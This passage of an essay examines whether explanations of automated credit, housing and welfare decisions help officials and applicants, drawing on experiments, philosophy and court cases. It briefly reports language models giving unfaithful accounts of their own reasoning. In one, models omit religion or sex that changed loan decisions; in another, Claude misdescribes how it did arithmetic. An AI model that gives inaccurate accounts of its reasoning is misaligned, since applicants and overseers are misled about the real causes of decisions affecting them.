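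These texts accurately described the calculation, which is why the result matters for credit. Suppose the stranger's missed payment is on the applicant's file and the officer reads that "a recent missed payment indicates difficulty in managing existing debts". The sentence is right about which factor lowered her score, but it also makes the mistake seem plausible, which could make the officer less likely to ask whether the payment was hers. A warning that the data look unusual might help, and Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing it separately, before the text.

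### When checking is cheap

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments, but in one they raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes this experiment, in which Ruth Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Participants tried each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

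The other problems were logic questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Advice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's stated probability | 47.0% |
| Answer and an explanation by human experts | 55.5% |
| Answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

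Only the group that saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI. When the AI was wrong, this group gave the right answer in 47.5% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the group that saw probabilities. If readers had simply deferred to fluent text, they could not have beaten the AI.

SmarterArticles suggests that the difference lies in how easily people can check what they read. In a logic question, a reader told that an argument confuses correlation with causation can check the passage. An explanation of a visual puzzle turns shapes into words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes before she can check it. This is plausible, but the tasks, models and styles of explanation all differed between the experiments, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the reason. They first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*, but in August 2026 they gave it a more cautious title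 and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested directly how the effort of checking an AI's explanation affects over-reliance on the AI. According to SmarterArticles, 731 people across five studies solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, and all three affected over-reliance. People seem to check an explanation when it is worth the effort and otherwise accept the AI's answer, which could account for some of the earlier failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of a reading task in which examining the AI's explanation took as much work as doing the task oneself, so Vasconcelos was not surprised that people just accepted the answer.

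A loan officer can easily check the statement "repayments take $600 of her $2,800 a month", because both figures are in the file. Checking "applicants with her profile have a higher risk of default" would take a statistical study. When a narrative includes both statements, the officer can easily verify only the first, but its presence may make the second seem more credible.

Another approach is to make people think before they defer to the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that explanations alone have done little to reduce over-reliance because people mostly decide by mental shortcuts. They found that over-reliance can be reduced by procedures that force people to engage with the problem, for example by making their own decision before they see the AI's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*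 (2024) notes that people like these procedures less and that some take longer. It also cites a fact-checking experiment in which people saw reasons why a claim might be true or false. They were less likely to follow the language model when it was wrong. This supports the suggestion by Herrewijnen and colleagues, and by Sarkar, that a model should set out arguments on both sides and leave the decision to a person.

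### Choosing what the reader sees

Showing people fewer explanations can also help. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 284 people to predict either incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. A conventional model gave a recommendation, and GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each feature might support it. Showing people all the analyses, at once or one at a time, did not significantly change their accuracy or their over-reliance on the model. In a second experiment, software chose which analyses to show and when to stop. People then made significantly more accurate decisions and followed the model less when it was wrong.

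The software chose analyses for their expected effect on the person's answer, not for how faithfully they described the model's reasoning. GPT-4 had no access to the model's internals and was told to justify the recommendation whether or not it was right. The software first estimated the best answer by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone. It then used data on earlier participants' reactions to pick the analysis most likely to lead this person to that answer. When the estimate differed from the model's recommendation, the software had to pick an analysis that people tended to find unconvincing.

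So the participants made better decisions because the software steered them well. They did not need to understand the model, and the method could have worked even with entirely unfaithful explanations. A bank could use it to steer its officers towards whatever answer it preferred. The experiment is good evidence that selecting explanations can reduce over-reliance, but it also means better decisions do not prove that an explanation informed anybody.

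### Officers who would rather not know

All these experiments showed people the explanation, but a loan officer in a real bank may be free to ignore it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of who would repay. Participants could ask why the AI considered one applicant riskier than another. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that they often chose not to, even though the answer could have revealed that race or sex had influenced the prediction. They skipped explanations more often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

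Chan found that participants who did see the explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when they learned that it penalised women or applicants who were not white. This is the clearest case in which an explanation led an official to resist a recommendation for a reason the applicant would welcome. Participants overruled the AI less often when doing so would have cost them money, and Chan concludes that organisations can't leave the decision to read explanations entirely to individuals.

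Other researchers found a similar reaction but no benefit. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports on an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI if its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. Their corrections were no more accurate than other people's, because the mention of gender made them suspect bias but didn't help them identify which decisions were wrong. Bias that an explanation leaves out is more troubling for a bank that uses self-explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues found that language models rarely mention religion or sex when these change a loan decision, so an officer who relies on such mentions as a warning sign will usually see none.

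### The official and the applicant

These experiments hardly tested whether explanations reassure applicants into accepting bad decisions. The screeners, the people predicting incomes and Chan's loan officers were all deciding about somebody else, and had advice they could follow or reject. An applicant is responding to a decision that has already gone against her, so for her the equivalent of over-reliance is accepting a wrong refusal.

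The applicant wanted the loan, so she has a reason to look for faults in the letter, while the officer may have a reason to avoid them. She also knows at once about things the file may have wrong, such as whether the missed payment was hers, which the officer would have to make enquiries to find out. If people check explanations when checking is easy, a letter that names particular facts might help her judge the decision more than it helps him.

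But she can check only the facts. As Norvig pointed out, an applicant can't tell from a single letter whether a plausible reason was the real one. The officer at least sees many files and might notice that the model treats similar people differently.

The experiments on officials still matter to her indirectly. If the bank relies on an officer to catch the model's mistakes, and a narrative explanation makes the officer less likely to catch them, she is worse off even if she never sees it. A bank could guard against this by having the officer assess the file before seeing the model's recommendation and reasons.

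Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory went through 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade and found that only 126, or 0.7%, backed their claims with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30% to 40%.

A lender could run the missing experiment on its own refusals. It could send some applicants a bare refusal, some a list of factors and some an equally accurate narrative, then ask how fairly they thought the bank had treated them. Independent staff could review a sample of refusals from each group, including those of people who had not complained, to identify the wrong ones. If the narrative made people feel more fairly treated but no more likely to question a wrong refusal, it would have only reassured them. It would have helped them judge if disputes rose among applicants who were wrongly refused but not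 among the rest.

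## Can people use the reasons they are given to challenge a decision?

An applicant who is refused credit can use the bank's reasons in three ways. If the bank cites someone else's missed payment, she can have her file corrected. If it says her repayments are too high, she can pay down a loan and apply again. If its reasons show that it marks down everyone from her town, she can argue that the rule is wrong or unlawful.

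These uses call for different information. To correct her file, she has to know which facts the bank used, and to reapply, she has to know what would satisfy the rule. To attack the rule, she has to know what it is and why the bank thinks it is good. A letter that serves one of these purposes very well may be useless for the others.

### Informed self-advocacy

The best-known argument that institutions owe people such information is the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to tell decision-makers what they want before the rules are made, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the law. The interest matters most where people cannot realistically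 opt out and somebody else has both the power and the knowledge, as with jobs, credit and welfare.

An interest does not by itself establish a right, because a right restricts what others may do. Vredenburgh therefore asks whether explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do, and whether everyone could reasonably accept the burdens they impose. One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness without an explanation. Kyle Behm had such evidence but no explanation. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected that the tests discriminated against people like his son and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases.

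Behm's case seems to count against a right to explanation, because evidence was enough for him. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Suppose a candidate learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether it measures that at all. If the employer had to state why the score counts, she would have a claim to dispute.

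So Vredenburgh wants explanations to include the rule and the main reasons for having it. For people planning ahead, explanations should also cover what generally leads to the outcomes the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. She concedes that most readers would not understand a detailed account, and that tailoring one to each person would cost too much. As a compromise, she proposes that the institution, or an expert available free of charge, provide a general description of the rule.

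That works well for a scorecard. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on software that builds a simpler imitation of the model, and any imitation simple enough to read will be wrong about some people. An applicant it is wrong about would be arguing against a rule that the bank never applied to her. According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

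### The nearest application that would have succeeded

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell suggested a simpler remedy, the counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Their method looks for the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. They hoped this would help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones in future.

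"Differs least" needs a measure, because nobody can compare $200 of income with one missed payment directly. One measure they used divides each change by the amount people typically differ on that feature and adds up the results:

distance = Σ ( |new value − old value| ÷ typical spread )

The woman with the scorecard earns $2,800 a month, repays $600 and has one missed payment on file. The table shows three changes, any one of which would have got her the loan, and gives the distance of each change for two invented groups of customers. In both groups, the typical spread of missed payments is one.

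| Change | Incomes spread by $500, repayments by $100 | Incomes spread by $100, repayments by $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by $200 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Repayments down by $200 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| No missed payment | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the first group of customers, the software would recommend that she earn more, and with the second, that she owe less, even though her application and the scorecard are the same in both cases. The nearest change also may not be the easiest one for her, and a counterfactual doesn't show her how to make it. Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the method usually treats features as independent even when they are related in real life, as when income affects savings.

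### A true reason and a second refusal

A counterfactual that software has tested on the rule will at least satisfy that rule, but there is no such assurance when a language model reads the rules and writes a letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a new single-author preprint, describes a constructed case about American public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars the family from admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B read the rules and the application, correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home, just as the stricter lender would refuse an applicant who fixed her income but not her debt.

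Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval. The person must still be asking for the same thing, so telling a student that she could have had a different grant doesn't count.

The paper also works out when knowing a single true reason is enough to get approved. A "reason" here is a set of facts that together guarantee a refusal, none of which can be left out. To be approved, a person has to change at least one fact in every reason that applies to her. Changing the facts in one reason can do this only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The family's two reasons, assets and home ownership, share no facts, so neither is enough.

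Suppose a lender refuses people with low incomes if they also have high debts or a recent default. An applicant with all three problems can be refused for two reasons, low income with high debts and low income with a default. Both reasons include her income, so a higher income would get her the loan. A letter that cites her income and debts is therefore recourse-valid. But it could still mislead her, because if she pays off her debts instead, the lender will refuse her over the default.

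Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals from seven sets of rules. Four sets control access to computer systems, and the others cover food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing only one. For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that were recourse-valid, meaning that fixing the problems they named would reverse the refusal, ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five frontier models, all commercial, each reached at least 92%. The average share fell as the number of reasons grew.

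| Reasons that applied | 11 small open models | 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The frontier models' results are strong, so a deployer that uses one has much less to worry about than the housing example suggests. The hardest cases remain a problem, and the law may make it worse. The official guidance on Regulation B advises American lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Arunkumar V points out that an applicant with more than four problems can receive a notice that follows this advice and still face another refusal.

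Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal which explanations would fail people who acted on them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a check on whether the explanation gave a real reason scored 0.49. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct did little better, and rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly. When asked instead whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, although a weaker judge scored only 0.67. A deployer that audits its letters for accuracy could therefore pass thousands that lead people to fix the wrong thing.

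Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models that had started below 90%. Asking three of the models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. The same three averaged 95% recourse-valid explanations when they received a complete list of reasons that software had calculated from the rules. Any deployer that owns the rules could supply such a list.

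Even the frontier scores are optimistic, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, whether or not the letter suggests that change. Arunkumar V also had 13 models, including two frontier models, write directly to the applicants, then used software to make the changes each letter proposed. Only 8% to 56% of the explanations led to approval, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% were recourse-valid. Another language model extracted the cited facts and the proposed changes from the letters, and nobody checked the extracted changes by hand. The rules are simplified and the applicants are invented, so the figures don't show how often the advice in real letters would lead to approval.

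Some applicants can't get approved whatever they do. In the three benefit programmes, facts an applicant cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship, were enough to settle between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals that had several reasons. An honest letter would tell these applicants that no change will help. Arunkumar V did not test whether language models do so.

### When the rule is the problem

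An applicant who tries to meet the bank's rule has accepted it. If the bank tells her "At $3,000 we would have approved you," she learns how to satisfy the bank but not whether $3,000 is a sensible requirement. Vredenburgh wants explanations to include the main reasons for the rule, which would help the applicant judge that.

Vredenburgh's example of the Australian government's welfare debt notices shows why the kind of explanation matters. An algorithm took people's yearly income, spread it evenly over the year, and flagged those who seemed to have earned too much in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in six months and claims benefits for the other six, when she earns nothing. The algorithm would treat her as earning $500 every week of the year. A counterfactual explanation might tell her that she would have received no notice if she had earned less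 that year. That could be true, but it would suggest that she had done something wrong. A one-sentence description of how the algorithm averaged her income would let her see the mistake.

Huang and Grote examine how far counterfactuals can help with this kind of challenge. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to win it. Contestability in this sense is narrower than the practical ability to have a decision corrected.

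They argue that the counterfactuals that help people contest a decision are mostly different from the ones that help them reapply. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" gives an applicant nothing she can change, but it is strong evidence of discrimination. Software that searches for small, practical changes will leave it out, and an employer that expects a complaint has good reason to send a different explanation, such as that a PhD would have got her the job.

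Testing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if a tester changes only her race or only her sex, but accept her if the tester changes both so that she is listed as a white man. With five characteristics and one alternative for each, there are already 31 combinations to test.

Other mistakes have nothing to do with discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the error, but the software might just as well choose one about something else. Showing her the file would be simpler and would let her catch every wrong entry she could recognise. They also imagine Yaojun, a vegan with thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. A hospital's model predicts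 that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. A counterfactual about his diet could show him that the model's reasoning doesn't fit his case, but only if he knows enough medicine to see it.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The applicant, rather than the bank, would then decide which counterfactuals she sees. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information. Case workers are expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. But their examples make a good case that without such help, people often won't be able to tell what a counterfactual is evidence of.

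### What should overturn a decision

A person who can start a review may still be unable to win it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should, by a deployer's own standards, make it reverse a decision. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Refusing an applicant is wrong in the strongest sense if she would have repaid, and they call this kind of error normatively contestable. Refusing her is wrong in a weaker sense if her true details, properly assessed, would have put her within the bank's own risk limit, and they call this kind epistemically contestable.

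Their main result is that common explanations, even combined with sound common sense, prove neither. Suppose the bank refuses the woman at $2,800 a month but would have approved her at $3,000. She may feel that two applicants so alike deserve the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Similarly, a LIME explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That looks absurd, and it may mean the model's estimates are wrong for someone similar to her, but her own refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that most models make errors somewhere, so finding one in a similar case is a weak reason to reverse her refusal. Some sharp boundaries are also justified, such as the one between applicants aged 17 and 18.

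Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that give people stronger grounds for a challenge. The most straightforward is an error in the person's file. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose file lists a missed payment. If she can prove that the missed payment wasn't hers, and the bank's own model approves her without it, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its model. To show this, she needs to see her data and run the model on the corrected version, so Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, want people to have limited access to the model.

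She might also bring facts that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, she could produce her drafts and the version history of her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given her answers alone, but a decision-maker should use all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice no one has a model that can evaluate a folder of drafts, so the student has to persuade a person.

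The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the bank trained 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 60 refused the applicant while 40 approved her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.

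That figure shows that her refusal depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for somebody to look at her file. It does not mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the bank may have picked one of 60 models that were right. Even if all 100 models agreed, that would not prove the decision right, since they could share the same mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all this under the GDPR, and that the usual explanations alone do not satisfy it. They ask for more than the Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. Their framework also does not cover rules that are themselves unjust or unlawful. A bank could apply its own standards consistently and still break the law, as a lender in Finland did.

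### A loan refused in Finland

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down, and he asked why. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company first answered that it didn't have to justify its decision. The company then said it had relied on a credit rating from a scoring service, which used statistical methods and data from various databases.

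This was true but incomplete, and he could not use it to challenge the decision because it included no fact he could correct or change and no rule he could object to. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official, who investigated for more than a year. The company had not asked about his income, and the service had scored him by his age, sex, first language and place of residence because he had no record of missed payments. It gave fewer points to members of groups in which bad credit records were more common. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers.

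The investigation also showed that the company would have given him the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language, which was the counterfactual he needed. With the limited access to the model that Huang and Grote propose, he could have found this out by asking two questions. Instead, he learned it only because an official with the power to investigate took up his complaint.

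Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found discrimination on several grounds at once, prohibited the practice, and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company said it would appeal but never did. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to March 21, 2018, more than two and a half years after the man wanted his building materials. The ruling also mattered beyond his case, as FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial regulator, told banks that they are responsible for the legality of their lending even when an outside agency supplies the score. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman thought the scoring procedure itself was not exceptional.

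The same company refused to explain its decision to another customer, an 83-year-old who had also bought building supplies, according to GDPR Register's *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint*. In 2019 a different official, the Data Protection Ombudsman, ordered the company to tell him the logic of the automated decision and its consequences for him. In both cases, a public authority had to intervene to get more information than the company was willing to give.

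### Teachers who could not check their scores

Vredenburgh opens with a similar problem in Washington, D.C., where from 2009 the city used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

Teachers in Houston went to court over whether they could challenge their performance scores. Their school district used a commercial system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company behind the system kept its code secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district explained that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole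 analysis, which could alter everybody else's score.

The teachers had their scores and a general account of how the method worked, but no teacher could use them to show that her own score was wrong. They could, however, challenge the system itself because of its secrecy. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let their claim of unfair procedure go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores were correct. It rejected their other constitutional claims. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

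They could make that argument because they worked for a public body, which must follow fair procedures before it takes away a protected job. A private employer that rejects a candidate has no such constitutional duty.

### How often do people win?

The people who made progress in these disputes had help: Behm from his father, the Finnish customers from public officials, and the Houston teachers from a union. The first answer they received was little use to any of them. But disputes that reach a court or a newspaper are unusual, and when a bank corrects a wrong entry after a phone call, no court records it. The famous cases may therefore make stated reasons look less useful than they are for correcting simple mistakes.

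The research doesn't settle whether people can use the reasons they are given to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote, and Freiesleben and colleagues, argue from principles and examples, and neither paper reports how many people who are refused ask for reasons or get the decision reversed. Arunkumar V used language models in place of human readers. That preprint cites experiments by Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues with human participants, in which ordinary lists of reasons helped people obtain an approval as often as counterfactuals did. But each refusal had only one reason, so the participants never faced the housing family's problem.

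Lenders could supply the missing figures by recording how many refused applicants ask for an explanation, how many then dispute the decision, and how many disputes succeed. The number of reversals alone would be hard to interpret. A bank that reversed one refusal in a thousand might be making very few mistakes, or it might be sending letters that give applicants no grounds for a dispute.

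## Can stated reasons hold an institution to account if they are not the true cause?

People can also sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions. If this happens often, a loan officer's letter may be no more faithful to the real cause than a language model's explanation. Yet courts and legislatures required officials, employers and lenders to give reasons long before any of them used AI. Either those courts and legislatures were mistaken, or a stated reason can be useful even when it poorly describes how the decision was made.

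### Stockings and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

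In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive. Disliking the teacher had made students dislike his accent, but they insisted that the accent had helped cause their dislike of him. In the same way, a loan officer who dislikes an applicant could sincerely come to find her finances worrying.

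Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who explain their responses may report a plausible cause rather than consult any memory of what went on in their minds. For example, students who read an extract from a novel said that a certain passage had increased its emotional impact. Students who read the extract without the passage predicted the same effect, but the passage made no detectable difference. Claude did something similar when it said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school.

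People can still be right about why they made a decision. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, so an officer who refuses someone because of enormous debts will probably say so, but one influenced by an accent is less likely to report it. They also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and other psychologists have argued that people know more about their own thinking than these experiments suggest.

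In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed.

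In most of the remaining cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the wrong woman had, while others described the woman they had originally picked. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. The lead researcher told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards ruled out that participants had just been afraid to say something odd was going on. Vogel (2024) later used the effect in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* to study how introspection fails without people noticing.

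The experiment shows that someone can explain a decision confidently and in detail while being wrong about what they decided. It doesn't show how often officials invent their reasons, because choosing between two photographs matters little and a loan officer can look at the file again.

### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use findings about human judgement to argue that regulators expect more of machines than people can provide. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, a reason no officer would put in a letter. They think judges are not much better. A judge who has already decided what would be fair may search the precedents until one supports that decision, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial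 judge's opinion of which witness to believe.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to demands for a system's inner workings. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, nobody asks for the state of her neurons. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues think the system should instead give the kinds of reasons people give, such as how much each factor counted or what change would have produced a different result. In his later paper, Zerilli adds that such an explanation must be able to track how the system behaves.

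This is a good argument against sending every applicant the weights of a neural network, but it does little to defend a letter whose reasons a language model made up. An applicant also has a grievance if a human officer turned her down because of her accent and gave a different reason, so the same evidence could justify asking more of human officers.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI systems are equally opaque, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, and we have had a long time to learn how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Hill's most dramatic example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, is far removed from consumer credit, but the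 argument applies there too. A bank knows something about prejudiced loan officers, and nothing comparable about a model that refuses an application because of a comma. This is mainly an argument for testing the model, because a letter giving plausible reasons for the refusal would be a poor way to discover that the comma caused it.

Other critics say that machines need stricter standards because nobody can dismiss, fine or imprison them. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to keep people from acting on bad motives, which machines don't have. But a bank that deploys a machine has motives and can pay a fine.

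Even without a penalty, people tend to hold themselves to what they have said. In follow-up experiments, Johansson's group showed participants the same pairs of faces again, and people often chose the face they had earlier defended by mistake. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted the altered answers as their own, and their opinions still showed the change a week later, particularly if they had given reasons. An officer who invents a rule about debt to explain one refusal may therefore start applying it. But a language model's weights don't change when it writes a letter, so the reason it gives one applicant has no effect on how it treats the next unless the bank retrains it or adds earlier letters to its instructions.

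### A reason covers more than one case

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the classic account of this kind of commitment in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a loan officer refuses a woman because her repayments take more than a fifth of her income. That reason applies to everyone in the same position, so the officer has committed himself to refusing them too, unless he can point to a relevant difference. Schauer thought this helped to explain why some decision-makers avoid giving reasons. American juries usually return a verdict without any, and the Supreme Court rarely explains why it declines to hear a case.

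The commitment doesn't depend on what caused the decision. Perhaps the officer really refused the woman because of her accent. If the next applicant has the same debts and an accent he likes, he must refuse that applicant too, find a relevant difference, or be inconsistent. The Legal Realists, a group of American legal thinkers, doubted that reasons constrain judges very much. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes their view that judges usually prefer an outcome first and then look for precedents to justify it. Even so, a reason chosen only to justify one outcome can count against the outcome a judge prefers in the next case.

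The more specific a stated reason is, the more it constrains the institution's later decisions. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, agrees that judges must give reasons but argues that they should sometimes avoid laying down a definite general rule, because they may be confident that a decision is right but much less confident that they can formulate a good rule for future cases. That makes sense for a court developing the law over decades. A bank that writes "insufficient income" without stating the threshold keeps the same freedom, but with less justification, because it already has a threshold or could choose one.

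A court's reasons also have an authority that a bank's lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent has practical authority over what the law is, as well as being evidence that an earlier court got the answer right. If a bank ignores its own refusal letter next week, the applicant needs some other rule to hold the bank to it.

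### How American courts use reasons they cannot verify

American courts seldom ask what an official was thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he had reached a decision. Judges mostly review the reasons an official gave and the records behind them. Three Supreme Court cases show how much judges can do with this evidence.

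*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) concerned the managers of a utility company who had bought its shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, saying that established court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the commission's experience of such reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this because the commission had not relied on it when it made the order. Courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

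This rule works even if nobody knows what really moved the commissioners. It stops an agency from defending a challenged decision with a better reason than the one it first gave. But the managers' victory was short, because the commission only had to decide again and was free to reach the same result. It did so on new grounds, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the truth of the employer's stated reason did matter. The company said it fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old who had worked there for forty years, for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and that a manager had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. A jury found age discrimination, an appeal court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeal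 court.

The Court held that once an employee has made a basic case of discrimination, jurors who find the employer's stated reason false may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. They don't have to infer this, since people also lie to cover up incompetence or a private quarrel. An employer therefore takes a risk when it states a reason, because disproving that reason may be enough for the employee to win.

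In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a government explanation as contrived, by five votes to four. The case concerned the Trump administration's plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding the question because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the voting rights reason had appeared late in that search.

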